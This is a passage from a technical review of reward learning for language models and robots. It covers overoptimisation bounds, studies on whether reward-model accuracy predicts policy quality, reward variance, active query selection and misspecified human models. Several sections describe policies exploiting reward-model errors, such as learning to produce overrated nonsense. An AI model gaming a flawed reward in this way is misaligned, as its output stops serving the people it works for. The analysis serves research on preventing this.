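$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true rewards, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The true rewards of different responses are assumed to be independent draws from a normal distribution.

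The limit on $K$ comes from the inequality that, for any positive $t$, the improvement is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Minimizing over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit on data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. At best, it can pick the highest of $2pM$ normal draws, which is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the average.

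Both limits grow slowly. If $2pM$ rises from 600 to 60,000, a hundredfold increase in data, the data limit rises by only 31%. This implies that developers should let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the data, since a larger $K$ risks overoptimisation without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The close fit is surprising because real reward models learn about one response from similar ones, which the theory leaves out. But the test used only one annotator model, and all the policies started from the same language model.

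### Does higher accuracy lead to better policies?

Ranking accuracy has no term for how far a policy will move, so whether it predicts the result of training is an empirical question. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the true reward while the other nine served as learned rewards, for a total of 90 pairs. They scored each policy by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

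$$\frac{J_R(\pi_{\hat R}) - J_R(\pi_0)}{J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_0)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\hat R}$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies obtained with the same settings from the learned and true rewards. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Policies trained on rewards of similar accuracy still differed considerably.

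Wen and colleagues also calculated what to expect if the learned reward were simply the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. In that case, an accuracy of $a$ means that each point of learned reward gained is worth, on average,

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

points of true reward. (They solved the relation numerically, but it has this closed form.) At 75% accuracy half of the gain is real, and at 90% about nine tenths is. More optimisation never lowers the true reward under this assumption. In their best-of-$n$ experiments, the true reward hardly fell with one of the ten models as the truth, but fell for almost every learned reward with another, even where accuracies were similar. Independent noise can't explain such a decline. It requires errors that become more common among the highest-scoring responses, like the overrated nonsense in the example.

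Frick and colleagues tested their benchmark against human votes. They used nine reward models to choose preferred and rejected responses, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning step. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. The reward models' scores on the benchmark had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings, while their scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those ratings. Four of the nine policies were rated slightly below the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error. One of the four was trained on the choices of the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

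With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics on the same nine policies to find the best predictor, which makes the highest correlation look stronger than it would on new policies.

The strongest correlation comes from a much larger sample of 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues had each model pick the best of 16 responses on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on those tests.

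The same benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of PPO training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced worse policies. But those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all produced policies that averaged around 60, so a higher benchmark score within that range brought no further benefit.

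Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. These came from a different lineage, meaning they were built from a different model than the policy was. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did much worse at training the Tulu policy, even though Instruct and Tulu descend from the same base model. Reward models trained on different prompts than those used in PPO also did worse, though the effect was weaker. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap.

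### Two judges with the same score

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a clear example of two rewards with nearly equal accuracy and opposite results. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that write out their reasons before naming the better response. These were the accuracies of two of them on three benchmarks, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
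|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 (in pairs) | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2 | 65.1 |

Both judges then supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score over eight tests collapsed with RRM-32B as the judge and rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B. The gains with Qwen3-14B came from three tests of general conversation, while scores in reasoning, coding and instruction following fell slightly.

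The judges differed in their reasons. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user who describes freezing during a presentation and receives one sympathetic response and one clinical one. A judge can correctly choose the sympathetic response because it uses bullet points. Training a policy with such a judge would reward bullet points, whether or not the response is sympathetic. Lai and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices rested on reasons that failed this check, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

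Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policies. The share of cases in which a judge's choice and reasons were both right had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. The higher correlation is impressive, but it is based on about seven judges, two of which were trained specifically to give the right reasons. One model also both wrote most of the reference reasons and checked the judges' reasons against them. Ordinary reward models can't be checked this way because they output only a number.

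### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the learned reward varies little among the responses the current policy is likely to give.

Suppose a reward model scores nonsense at 0 and sensible responses between 0.90 and 0.91, all in the right order. A policy that still produces a lot of nonsense gets a strong signal from these scores. A policy that produces only sensible responses gets almost equal scores, so it hardly changes, because reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would increase the differences, but developers usually rescale rewards to a standard range anyway.

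Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time in their bound is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Such an inaccurate model can still work if, for example, it scores the best of 1,000 responses far above the rest and reverses the order of the other 999. It ranks only 0.2% of pairs correctly, but it leads the policy to the best response.

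This second proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. But in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues also found that training on a learned reward with higher variance could work better than training on the true reward. They conclude that no reward model is best for every policy, because the same rewards can vary a lot among one policy's responses and very little among another's. This could partly explain why lineage mattered in PPO training, although Malik and colleagues didn't test this.

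### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues ask which mistakes in the learned reward change the outcome of training. In the simplest version of their theory, there is one prompt and each response has its own score, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training changes the logit of response $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat R(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability and $V$ is the policy's current average learned reward. A response therefore gains ground if its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already likely.

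An error in a response's learned reward is usually harmless if the learned reward is below average, because training makes the policy less likely to produce the response whether its learned reward is slightly or far below average. The exception is an error that pushes the best response below the average.

An error on a very unlikely response is also benign, at least for a while. In the example with the overrated nonsense, the rates at the start of training are 0.12 for the good response and 0.0012 for nonsense, so the good response gains a hundred times faster. But as the policy's average reward approaches 1, the good response stops gaining, while the reward for nonsense is still 1 above the average. With exact updates and enough time, nonsense overtakes the good response. The guarantee that Shang and colleagues prove holds for a fixed training time, and the highest starting probability it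 allows for the unlikely response shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Fluri and colleagues' result concerns the policy at the end of optimisation, so both results can be true.

Harmful errors come in two forms. If a bad response gets a higher learned reward than the best one, the policy can end up producing it. If a bad response is likely under the policy and gets a middling reward, the policy can keep producing it for a long time, even though the best response still has the highest reward.

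Some reward errors are beneficial because they keep the policy from getting stuck on responses whose true reward is mediocre. Shang and colleagues simulated a task in which the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, training on the true reward first concentrated the policy on it, and progress nearly stopped. When they wrongly set its reward to −1, the policy went straight to the best response. The time saved grows without limit as the best response becomes less likely at the start.

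A similar effect appeared in a real language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier and the reward gave half credit for satisfying either, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. It could learn both when only fully correct answers were rewarded. When the two constraints were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

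To use this in a benchmark, they changed the condition for counting a comparison as correct. With $K$ rejected responses $y_k^-$ per prompt, their harm-aware accuracy is

$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k \hat R(x_i, y_{i,k}^-) < \max\big\{\hat R(x_i, y_i^+),\ \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big]$$

where $\bar V(x_i)$ is the average learned reward of responses that the policy gives to the prompt. Suppose this average is 0.4 and the preferred response gets 0.1. If the rejected one gets 0.3, ordinary accuracy counts an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the policy will move away from both. If the rejected one gets 0.6, both measures count an error. The formula can be too lenient, since the preferred response may be the best one available, and then giving it 0.1 does harm.

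Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlations were below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and some were negative. Giving more weight to comparisons between likely responses didn't consistently help.

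### Why the studies disagree

The published correlations range from below zero to 0.87. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports two more low correlations, for a benchmark that tests whether reward models can predict what suits an individual user. The best model reached about 76% accuracy on that benchmark.

| Study | Reward models | Optimiser | Stand-in for the true reward | Correlation with accuracy |
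|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests of skills | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Visitors' votes | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-$n$ | Another reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Another reward model | 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Reinforcement learning | Eight tests of skills | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | A language model with the user's criteria | 0.37 (rank) |
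| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | A language model with the user's criteria | 0.26 (rank) |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4, some negative (rank) |

The choice of optimiser probably explains much of the spread. Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the rewards, which is what accuracy measures, and it can only return responses sampled from the starting policy. With 16 samples, the KL divergence from that policy is at most about 1.8. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between rewards and can move the policy much further, so low reward variance and rare overrated responses can affect it more. Frick and colleagues used DPO on a fixed set of responses from the starting model, and they warn that methods like PPO may place different demands on a reward model.

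The correlation also depends on which reward models are compared. Wen and colleagues built all of theirs from the same language model as the policy, so none had the wrong lineage. Their models also differed mainly in the amount of random label noise, which accuracy measures well. This may be why they found a fairly strong correlation even with PPO.

Correlations also shrink when the models being compared have similar scores. Suppose accuracy and policy quality have a correlation of 0.87 over a wide range of reward models. If researchers test only models whose accuracies are a quarter as spread out, and the scatter around the trend is unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.40. The judges in Lai and colleagues' study all scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so the study's low correlations are compatible with a much stronger relationship over a wider range. These correlations are still relevant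 to developers, who usually have to choose between good models with similar scores.

With only six reward models, a rank correlation of 0.26 or 0.37 is indistinguishable from zero. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for each model's accuracy, but these don't reduce the uncertainty in the correlation that comes from having so few models. Their policy also had only 0.5 billion parameters.

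The studies also differ in their tasks and in what they use as a stand-in for the truth. Frick and colleagues took the benchmark votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings from the same website, which makes prediction easier. Visitors to the site also rate highly whatever persuades them, and they can be misled. Malik and colleagues mostly tested skills with checkable answers, and their benchmark covers many of the same skills.

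None of this fully explains the results of Shang and colleagues. They chose reward models with a wide range of benchmark scores, and they used ArmoRM to judge both the reward models' accuracy and the policies. They also measured accuracy on prompts from the policies' training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the policies' performance even less well. Their study is the strongest evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor predictor of reinforcement learning results, even when the labels and the final evaluation use the same standard.

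Better test data can make accuracy somewhat more predictive. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, because PPO pushes the policy towards top-ranked responses. For best-of-$n$, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two also improved the predictions. A measure of calibration was almost unrelated to the outcome. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

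For developers who plan to use reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the base model of the developer's own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

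## Posterior entropy and information gain

Ranking accuracy scores a single learned reward. When a method produces a posterior, researchers can also score how far the feedback has narrowed it. The usual measure is posterior entropy. If candidate $R_i$ has probability $p_i$ after the feedback $\mathcal D$, then

$$H(R \mid \mathcal D) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one candidate has all the probability, and $\log_2 n$ bits when $n$ candidates are equally likely. A robot can calculate it without knowing the true reward or collecting extra labels, so it can use entropy even when learning from a real person.

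When the candidates are continuous weights, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy depends on the units. Doubling the scale of one weight adds one bit, and the entropy can be negative. The change in entropy from one answer to the next doesn't depend on the units.

### Entropy and regret in the two buildings

| Posterior | Entropy | Regret, building one | Regret, building two |
|---|---|---|---|
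| Spread | 1.58 bits | 0 | 10 |
| Concentrated | 0.62 bits | 10 | 10 |

The concentrated posterior scores much better on entropy, but it does worse in building one and no better in building two. The spread posterior's three candidates all rank route A first. They differ only in how they rank B and C, which the robot doesn't take, so this uncertainty is harmless. The concentrated posterior puts 90% of its probability on R4, which ranks the worst route, C, first.

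The spread posterior's uncertainty does matter in building two, because its candidates disagree about routes D and E, and a single answer about those routes would have corrected the robot.

An answer that corrects the robot can raise the entropy. Suppose the robot has the concentrated posterior and asks whether the person prefers A or C, and the person says A. Under the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$, this answer has a probability of 0.7% if R4 is correct, so R4's posterior probability drops from 90% to 6%, and R1's rises from 5% to 50%. The entropy rises from 0.62 to 1.69 bits, while regret falls from 10 to 0 in both buildings. The margin is small in building two, where D now has an average value of 5.04 and E has 4.96.

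Entropy therefore includes uncertainty that no decision depends on, and it doesn't measure whether the favoured candidate is right. Asking different questions can help with the first problem. Confidence in a wrong reward is harder to correct, because the robot uses the same posterior to choose its questions.

### Volume removal and its trivial questions

An active learner chooses each query with an acquisition function, a score for how useful the answer is likely to be. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons by volume removal. In a driving simulator, their method approached the desired reward faster than non-active methods.

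To score a question, the robot considers each possible answer in turn. It multiplies every candidate's probability by the likelihood of that answer, as in Bayes' rule, but doesn't rescale the results. What is left adds up to the predicted probability of the answer, $P(q \mid Q)$, and the rest is the volume that the answer removes. The average over answers is

$$1 - \sum_q P(q \mid Q)^2$$

For a comparison of two trajectories, this is at most 0.5, which occurs when the robot assigns each answer a probability of 50%. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proves that showing the same trajectory twice reaches this maximum, even though the answer is then random and contains no information about the reward. Nearly identical trajectories are also a problem. A car that is unsure how fast to merge might ask the person to choose between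 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour, which few people could tell apart.

### Information gain

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) proposed information gain as a replacement, and Bıyık and colleagues developed it further. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. The same quantity can also be written in terms of the answer:

$$I(R; q \mid Q) = H(R \mid \mathcal D) - \mathbb{E}_q\big[H(R \mid \mathcal D, Q, q)\big] = H(q \mid Q, \mathcal D) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[H(q \mid Q, R)\big]$$

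In the second version, the first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the reward, because the person may find it hard to choose. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't easily predict. If the question compares two identical trajectories, the terms are equal and the information gain is zero.

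These are the scores of three questions under the spread posterior, again with $\beta = 1$. The last column is the average reduction in regret in building two, taken over the posterior:

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain | Regret avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A? | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 |
| B or C? | 0.41 | 0.40 bits | 0 |
| D or E? | 0.44 | 0.92 bits | 3.3 |

Volume removal picks the pointless question, whereas information gain picks the useful one only because D and E differ so much in value that the person would almost never choose wrongly. If the person never made mistakes, asking about B and C would also gain 0.92 bits without reducing the robot's expected regret in either building.

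Bıyık and colleagues compared the two acquisition functions on four simulated tasks, with 100 runs each, and measured learning by the weight cosine. Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, both with and without the option for the simulated user to answer "about equal", which prevents identical trajectories from getting the best volume-removal score.

They then tested both methods with people, 15 on two simulated tasks and 12 on a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. After the simulated tasks, they also compared a trajectory optimised for each learned reward and significantly preferred the one from information gain. This is stronger evidence than the cosine, because people judged the behaviour itself. It may slightly overstate the advantage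 of information gain, since participants had first ranked the features to make their answers more consistent. It also shows only that information gain beats a rule that selects unanswerable questions, not whether a robot should try to reduce entropy at all.

### Maximum regret

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, argue that it shouldn't, because many different weights lead to the same path. Their method draws a sample of possible weights and finds the best path for each. It then looks for two weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ that are both plausible but would be costly to confuse, by maximising

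$$P(w \mid \mathcal D)\,P(w' \mid \mathcal D)\,\big[r(w, w') + r(w', w)\big]$$

Here $r(w, w')$ measures how badly the best path for $w$ does when $w'$ is the true reward. The person then compares the two best paths. In building one, all the candidates in the spread posterior have the same best route, so this score is zero and the robot has nothing to ask. In building two, it asks about D and E.

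Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain over ten questions, using simulated users. In a driving task with four features, information gain found more accurate weights, but the two methods' paths were about equally good. With more features, maximum regret had an average path error close to zero after eight questions, while information gain made little progress after the sixth. A third task had 19 weights, most of them for areas that a mobile robot should seek out or avoid. The two methods learned the weights equally badly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions.

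The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. In the four-feature driving task, simulated users picked the better path with an average probability of 94%, compared with 84% for information-gain questions. When confusing two paths would lead to high regret, the paths tend to differ clearly in value, so the method produces easy questions without aiming for them. Its main drawback is having to find the best trajectory for each reward it considers, which is difficult in complex environments.

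### Information about differences in return

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, keep information gain but apply it to a different quantity. Their method works in four steps:

1. Draw several rewards from the posterior and train a policy for each, which gives a set of policies that might be optimal.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
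3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Update the posterior and repeat.

They illustrate this with a robot that collects food for someone and can make only four moves. Either of two routes might be best. Both pass the cherry but not the pear, so the person's opinion of those fruits can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

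In two harder tasks, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a simulated expert rated clips of its movement. This was the regret after 20 queries:

| Query selection | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information about return differences | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Ordinary information gain was no better than random selection. It spread its queries over the whole corridor, whereas Lindner and colleagues' method first queried near the starting point and moved away from it as the robot's policy improved. The better policies did not necessarily come with a more accurate reward, as measured by the weight cosine.

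The method's advantage over ordinary information gain was small in the usual driving simulator. On standard locomotion tasks with neural networks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on some tasks, including HalfCheetah. It needed about 40 hours of computation in the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

Lindner and colleagues warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments. For example, if the robot with the spread posterior is trained only in building one, every plausible policy takes A, so the difference in return is zero. The robot would stop asking questions and would then take the worst route in building two.

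### Choosing which differences matter

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what the reward is for. The designer supplies a function $f$ that measures how similar two rewards are in the relevant respect, and the robot picks the question that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q\; \mathbb{E}_{w, w' \sim P(\cdot \mid \mathcal D, Q, q)}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]$$

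For each possible answer, the formula uses two rewards drawn from the resulting posterior, one of which stands in for the unknown true reward. Once all plausible rewards are equivalent under $f$, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain. If $f$ is the log of the posterior probability, the formula becomes ordinary information gain.

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of $f$. One measures whether two rewards predict the same answers, another is the negative EPIC distance, and the third compares the probabilities that the two rewards give a set of trajectories under the Boltzmann model. The designer can calculate them on examples from the environment where the reward will be used. In one experiment, a robot arm learned from simulated answers where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the researchers evaluated the reward on a different model of arm.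 In another, the learner compared comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, and the researchers tested the reward on a philosophy forum. Every version they tried in these experiments beat information gain.

The comparison favours the new method because the method uses examples from the target environment, which ordinary information gain does not use, and because the researchers scored the results with the same similarity measures that the method optimises. They did not report the regret of a policy in the target environment. In the Reddit experiment, the "true" preferences were random weightings of features such as readability and sentiment, so it provides little evidence about real readers.

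Even a well-chosen $f$ only measures whether plausible rewards agree with one another. Let $f$ be 1 if two rewards lead to the same route in building two and 0 otherwise. Two draws from the concentrated posterior agree about 90% of the time, mostly on E, the wrong route, compared with 56% for the spread posterior.

### When entropy and regret agree

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) separates two goals that research on active learning often treats as one. The first is to learn the reward itself, for example to understand what drives a mouse in a maze, and low posterior entropy is a reasonable objective for this. The second is to find a policy with low regret, for example so that a robot can perform a task. In the paper's set-up, the learner picks a starting state and an expert demonstrates the task from there.

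They found that an earlier acquisition function, action entropy, can fail at both goals. It picks starting states from which the expert's actions are hard to predict. One of their gridworlds has a "jail", a state the agent can't leave. Every action there is equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses at random and the action entropy stays high however much the learner has learned. Action entropy selected the jail for every demonstration, and the learner learned nothing useful. As in volume removal, the problem is that the score includes the expert's own randomness instead of subtracting it. Two information-gain rules that Bajgar and colleagues propose both found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

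Another earlier rule, policy entropy, measures uncertainty about the expert's exact action probabilities. In one state of a small example, the better action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1. In a second state, each action is independently worth 2 or 3. The best action is uncertain only in the second state, but policy entropy is higher in the first (1 bit versus 0.86), so the learner would ask about the state where it already knows the best action.

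One of Bajgar and colleagues' own rules targets information about the reward, and the other targets information about regret. For each state and alternative action, the regret rule tracks whether the learner's current choice is at least as good, slightly worse or clearly worse. A weighted version gives more importance to states that the learner's policy visits often.

They compared these rules on random gridworlds, with the expert labelling one state at a time. On a 10 by 10 grid with only two possible starting states, the weighted regret rule reached zero regret by step 50. It did much better than the others, including the rule for learning the reward and a rule that queries states with a high value-at-risk, a measure of how large the loss might be. The unweighted regret rule did no better than these two, so most of the weighted rule's advantage came from ignoring states that the policy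 rarely visits.

On an 8 by 8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the reward and regret rules performed about equally well on both entropy and regret. An agent that can start in any cell needs to make a good decision in every cell, so most of the uncertainty can lead to bad decisions. Entropy is therefore a more reasonable proxy for regret when the agent has to act in many situations than when it repeats a narrow task.

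Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations their regret rule needs to find a reliable policy. The bound is extremely loose. For 64 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta = 2$, and a 90% chance that regret is below 0.1, it is about two trillion. The 90% is a probability under the posterior, so it depends on the human model being correct.

### Certainty about the wrong reward

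When the human model is wrong, more feedback can make the posterior more certain without making it more accurate. As answers accumulate, the posterior settles on the candidate whose predictions are closest to the person's actual answers:

$$\arg\min_i\; \mathbb{E}_Q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{person}}(\cdot \mid Q)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid Q, R_i)\big)\Big]$$

With enough answers, the posterior concentrates on the true reward if the model of how the person answers is right and the questions can distinguish the candidate rewards. If the model is wrong, the posterior concentrates on whichever reward best fits the person's answers, including their mistakes. The fit is averaged over the questions the robot asks, so a different acquisition function can lead to a different wrong reward.

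Suppose the person in building one has reward R1 but judges routes by their first few metres, and C starts through a pleasant courtyard. When asked to choose between A and C, the person picks C nine times out of ten. The robot starts with all four candidates equally likely and assumes the answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$. After ten answers, R4 has a probability of 99.9% and the entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 0.01. The robot takes C in building one and E in building two, with a regret of 10 each time. The person chose A 10% of the time, although under R4 they would do so less than 1% of the time. This poor fit is a warning sign that would show up in held-out likelihood but doesn't show up in the entropy.

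*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar failure with demonstrations. In a gridworld with one reward at the top and another at the bottom, a short-sighted person heads for the bottom one because the top one is too far ahead to notice. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. Across random environments and a car simulation, wrongly assuming that the person was Boltzmann-rational did far more damage than the irrationality itself. A robot with the right model of the person could often allow for the irrationality.

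Bıyık and colleagues found a related problem when they used demonstrations to set the prior for later questions. One demonstration helped in all three simulated tasks. In a robot-arm task where good demonstrations were hard to produce, three demonstrations made learning slower than one did, though still faster than none. They explain that poor demonstrations concentrated the prior further from the true reward.

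### How accurate the human model has to be

No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters how much small errors in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for methods that fit the single most likely reward to demonstrations, and prove both a pessimistic and an optimistic result.

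The pessimistic theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any recorded demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state, but for whom the squared error of the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour only at the exact actions in the recording, making those actions very likely while almost identical ones stay unlikely. Real people are unlikely to deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

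The optimistic theorem rules them out by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes vanilla more likely again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

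where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\pi^*$ the person's actual behaviour, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model and $c$ the strength of the concavity. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Because the error is squared, halving the limit on it requires a human model with a quarter of the divergence.

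In gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, Hong and colleagues also found that small divergences did not produce large reward errors, both with simulated biases and with demonstrations from real people. This is encouraging for work on better human models, but it is compatible with the damage reported in *Human irrationality*, since treating a short-sighted person as a long-term planner may be a large error. The theorem assumes that the data identify a single reward, and it measures distance between parameters, which may not reflect the effect on behaviour. Hong and colleagues also describe a simple navigation task that violates the concavity assumption.

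### Preferences that reflect regret

The standard model of comparisons assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, which may be systematically wrong. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Their model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each clip's return with the sum of its advantages, $\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$. The advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the negative of the return lost by taking action $a$ instead of an optimal one, so the sum is the negative of the clip's regret.

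Suppose an agent has to reach a goal and every step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But each step away wastes one step and makes another necessary, so the second clip has a regret of 4. With $\beta = 1$, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to how most people would choose. Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described real people's preferences better and that the rewards learned with it performed better, though they had not yet tested it with deep learning.

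*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people answer according to regret but the method assumes summed reward. The method then learns the advantage function and treats it as a reward. In the example, it learns a reward of 0 for a step towards the goal and -2 for a step away, although the true reward for both is -1. This may do no harm in the original environment, where the advantage amounts to a shaped version of the true reward. But the learned rewards depend on the route to the goal that was open when people gave their answers. If someone blocks that route and leaves only a detour that starts in the opposite direction, an agent that still gets a reward of 0 for trying to move forward could push against the barrier forever.

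## Query counts and human effort

An acquisition function is meant to get more out of each answer, so researchers usually judge it by how quickly a method improves as answers come in. They plot a learning curve of performance against the number of queries. Performance can be any of the metrics described so far, such as return, weight cosine or ranking accuracy.

### Reading a learning curve

Here are two invented learning curves, one for a method that selects its questions actively and one for a method that picks them at random:

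| Queries | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, active selection | 50 | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Score, random selection | 60 | 75 | 90 | 95 |

Papers usually reduce such curves to one number per method. Active selection does better on the number of queries needed to reach a score of 80, with 20 against about 27 for random selection. Random selection does better by two points on the score after a fixed budget of 40 queries. Some papers use the average height of the curve, which is slightly higher for active selection up to 40 queries (77.7 against 77.5) but higher for random selection up to 80 queries (86.1 against 84.1).

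*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) evaluates five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty by the average height of a curve showing the log-likelihood of preferences. Three of the five gained significantly from active selection. The paper's own method did about as well with random questions as with actively selected ones.

The best way to choose queries can also depend on which metric is plotted against the query count. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared query selection methods on a task of directing traffic where two roads merge. After ten rounds of queries, the reward learned through active selection had a ranking accuracy of 88%, against 84% for random selection. But the policy trained on the actively learned reward scored lower, 89 against 110.

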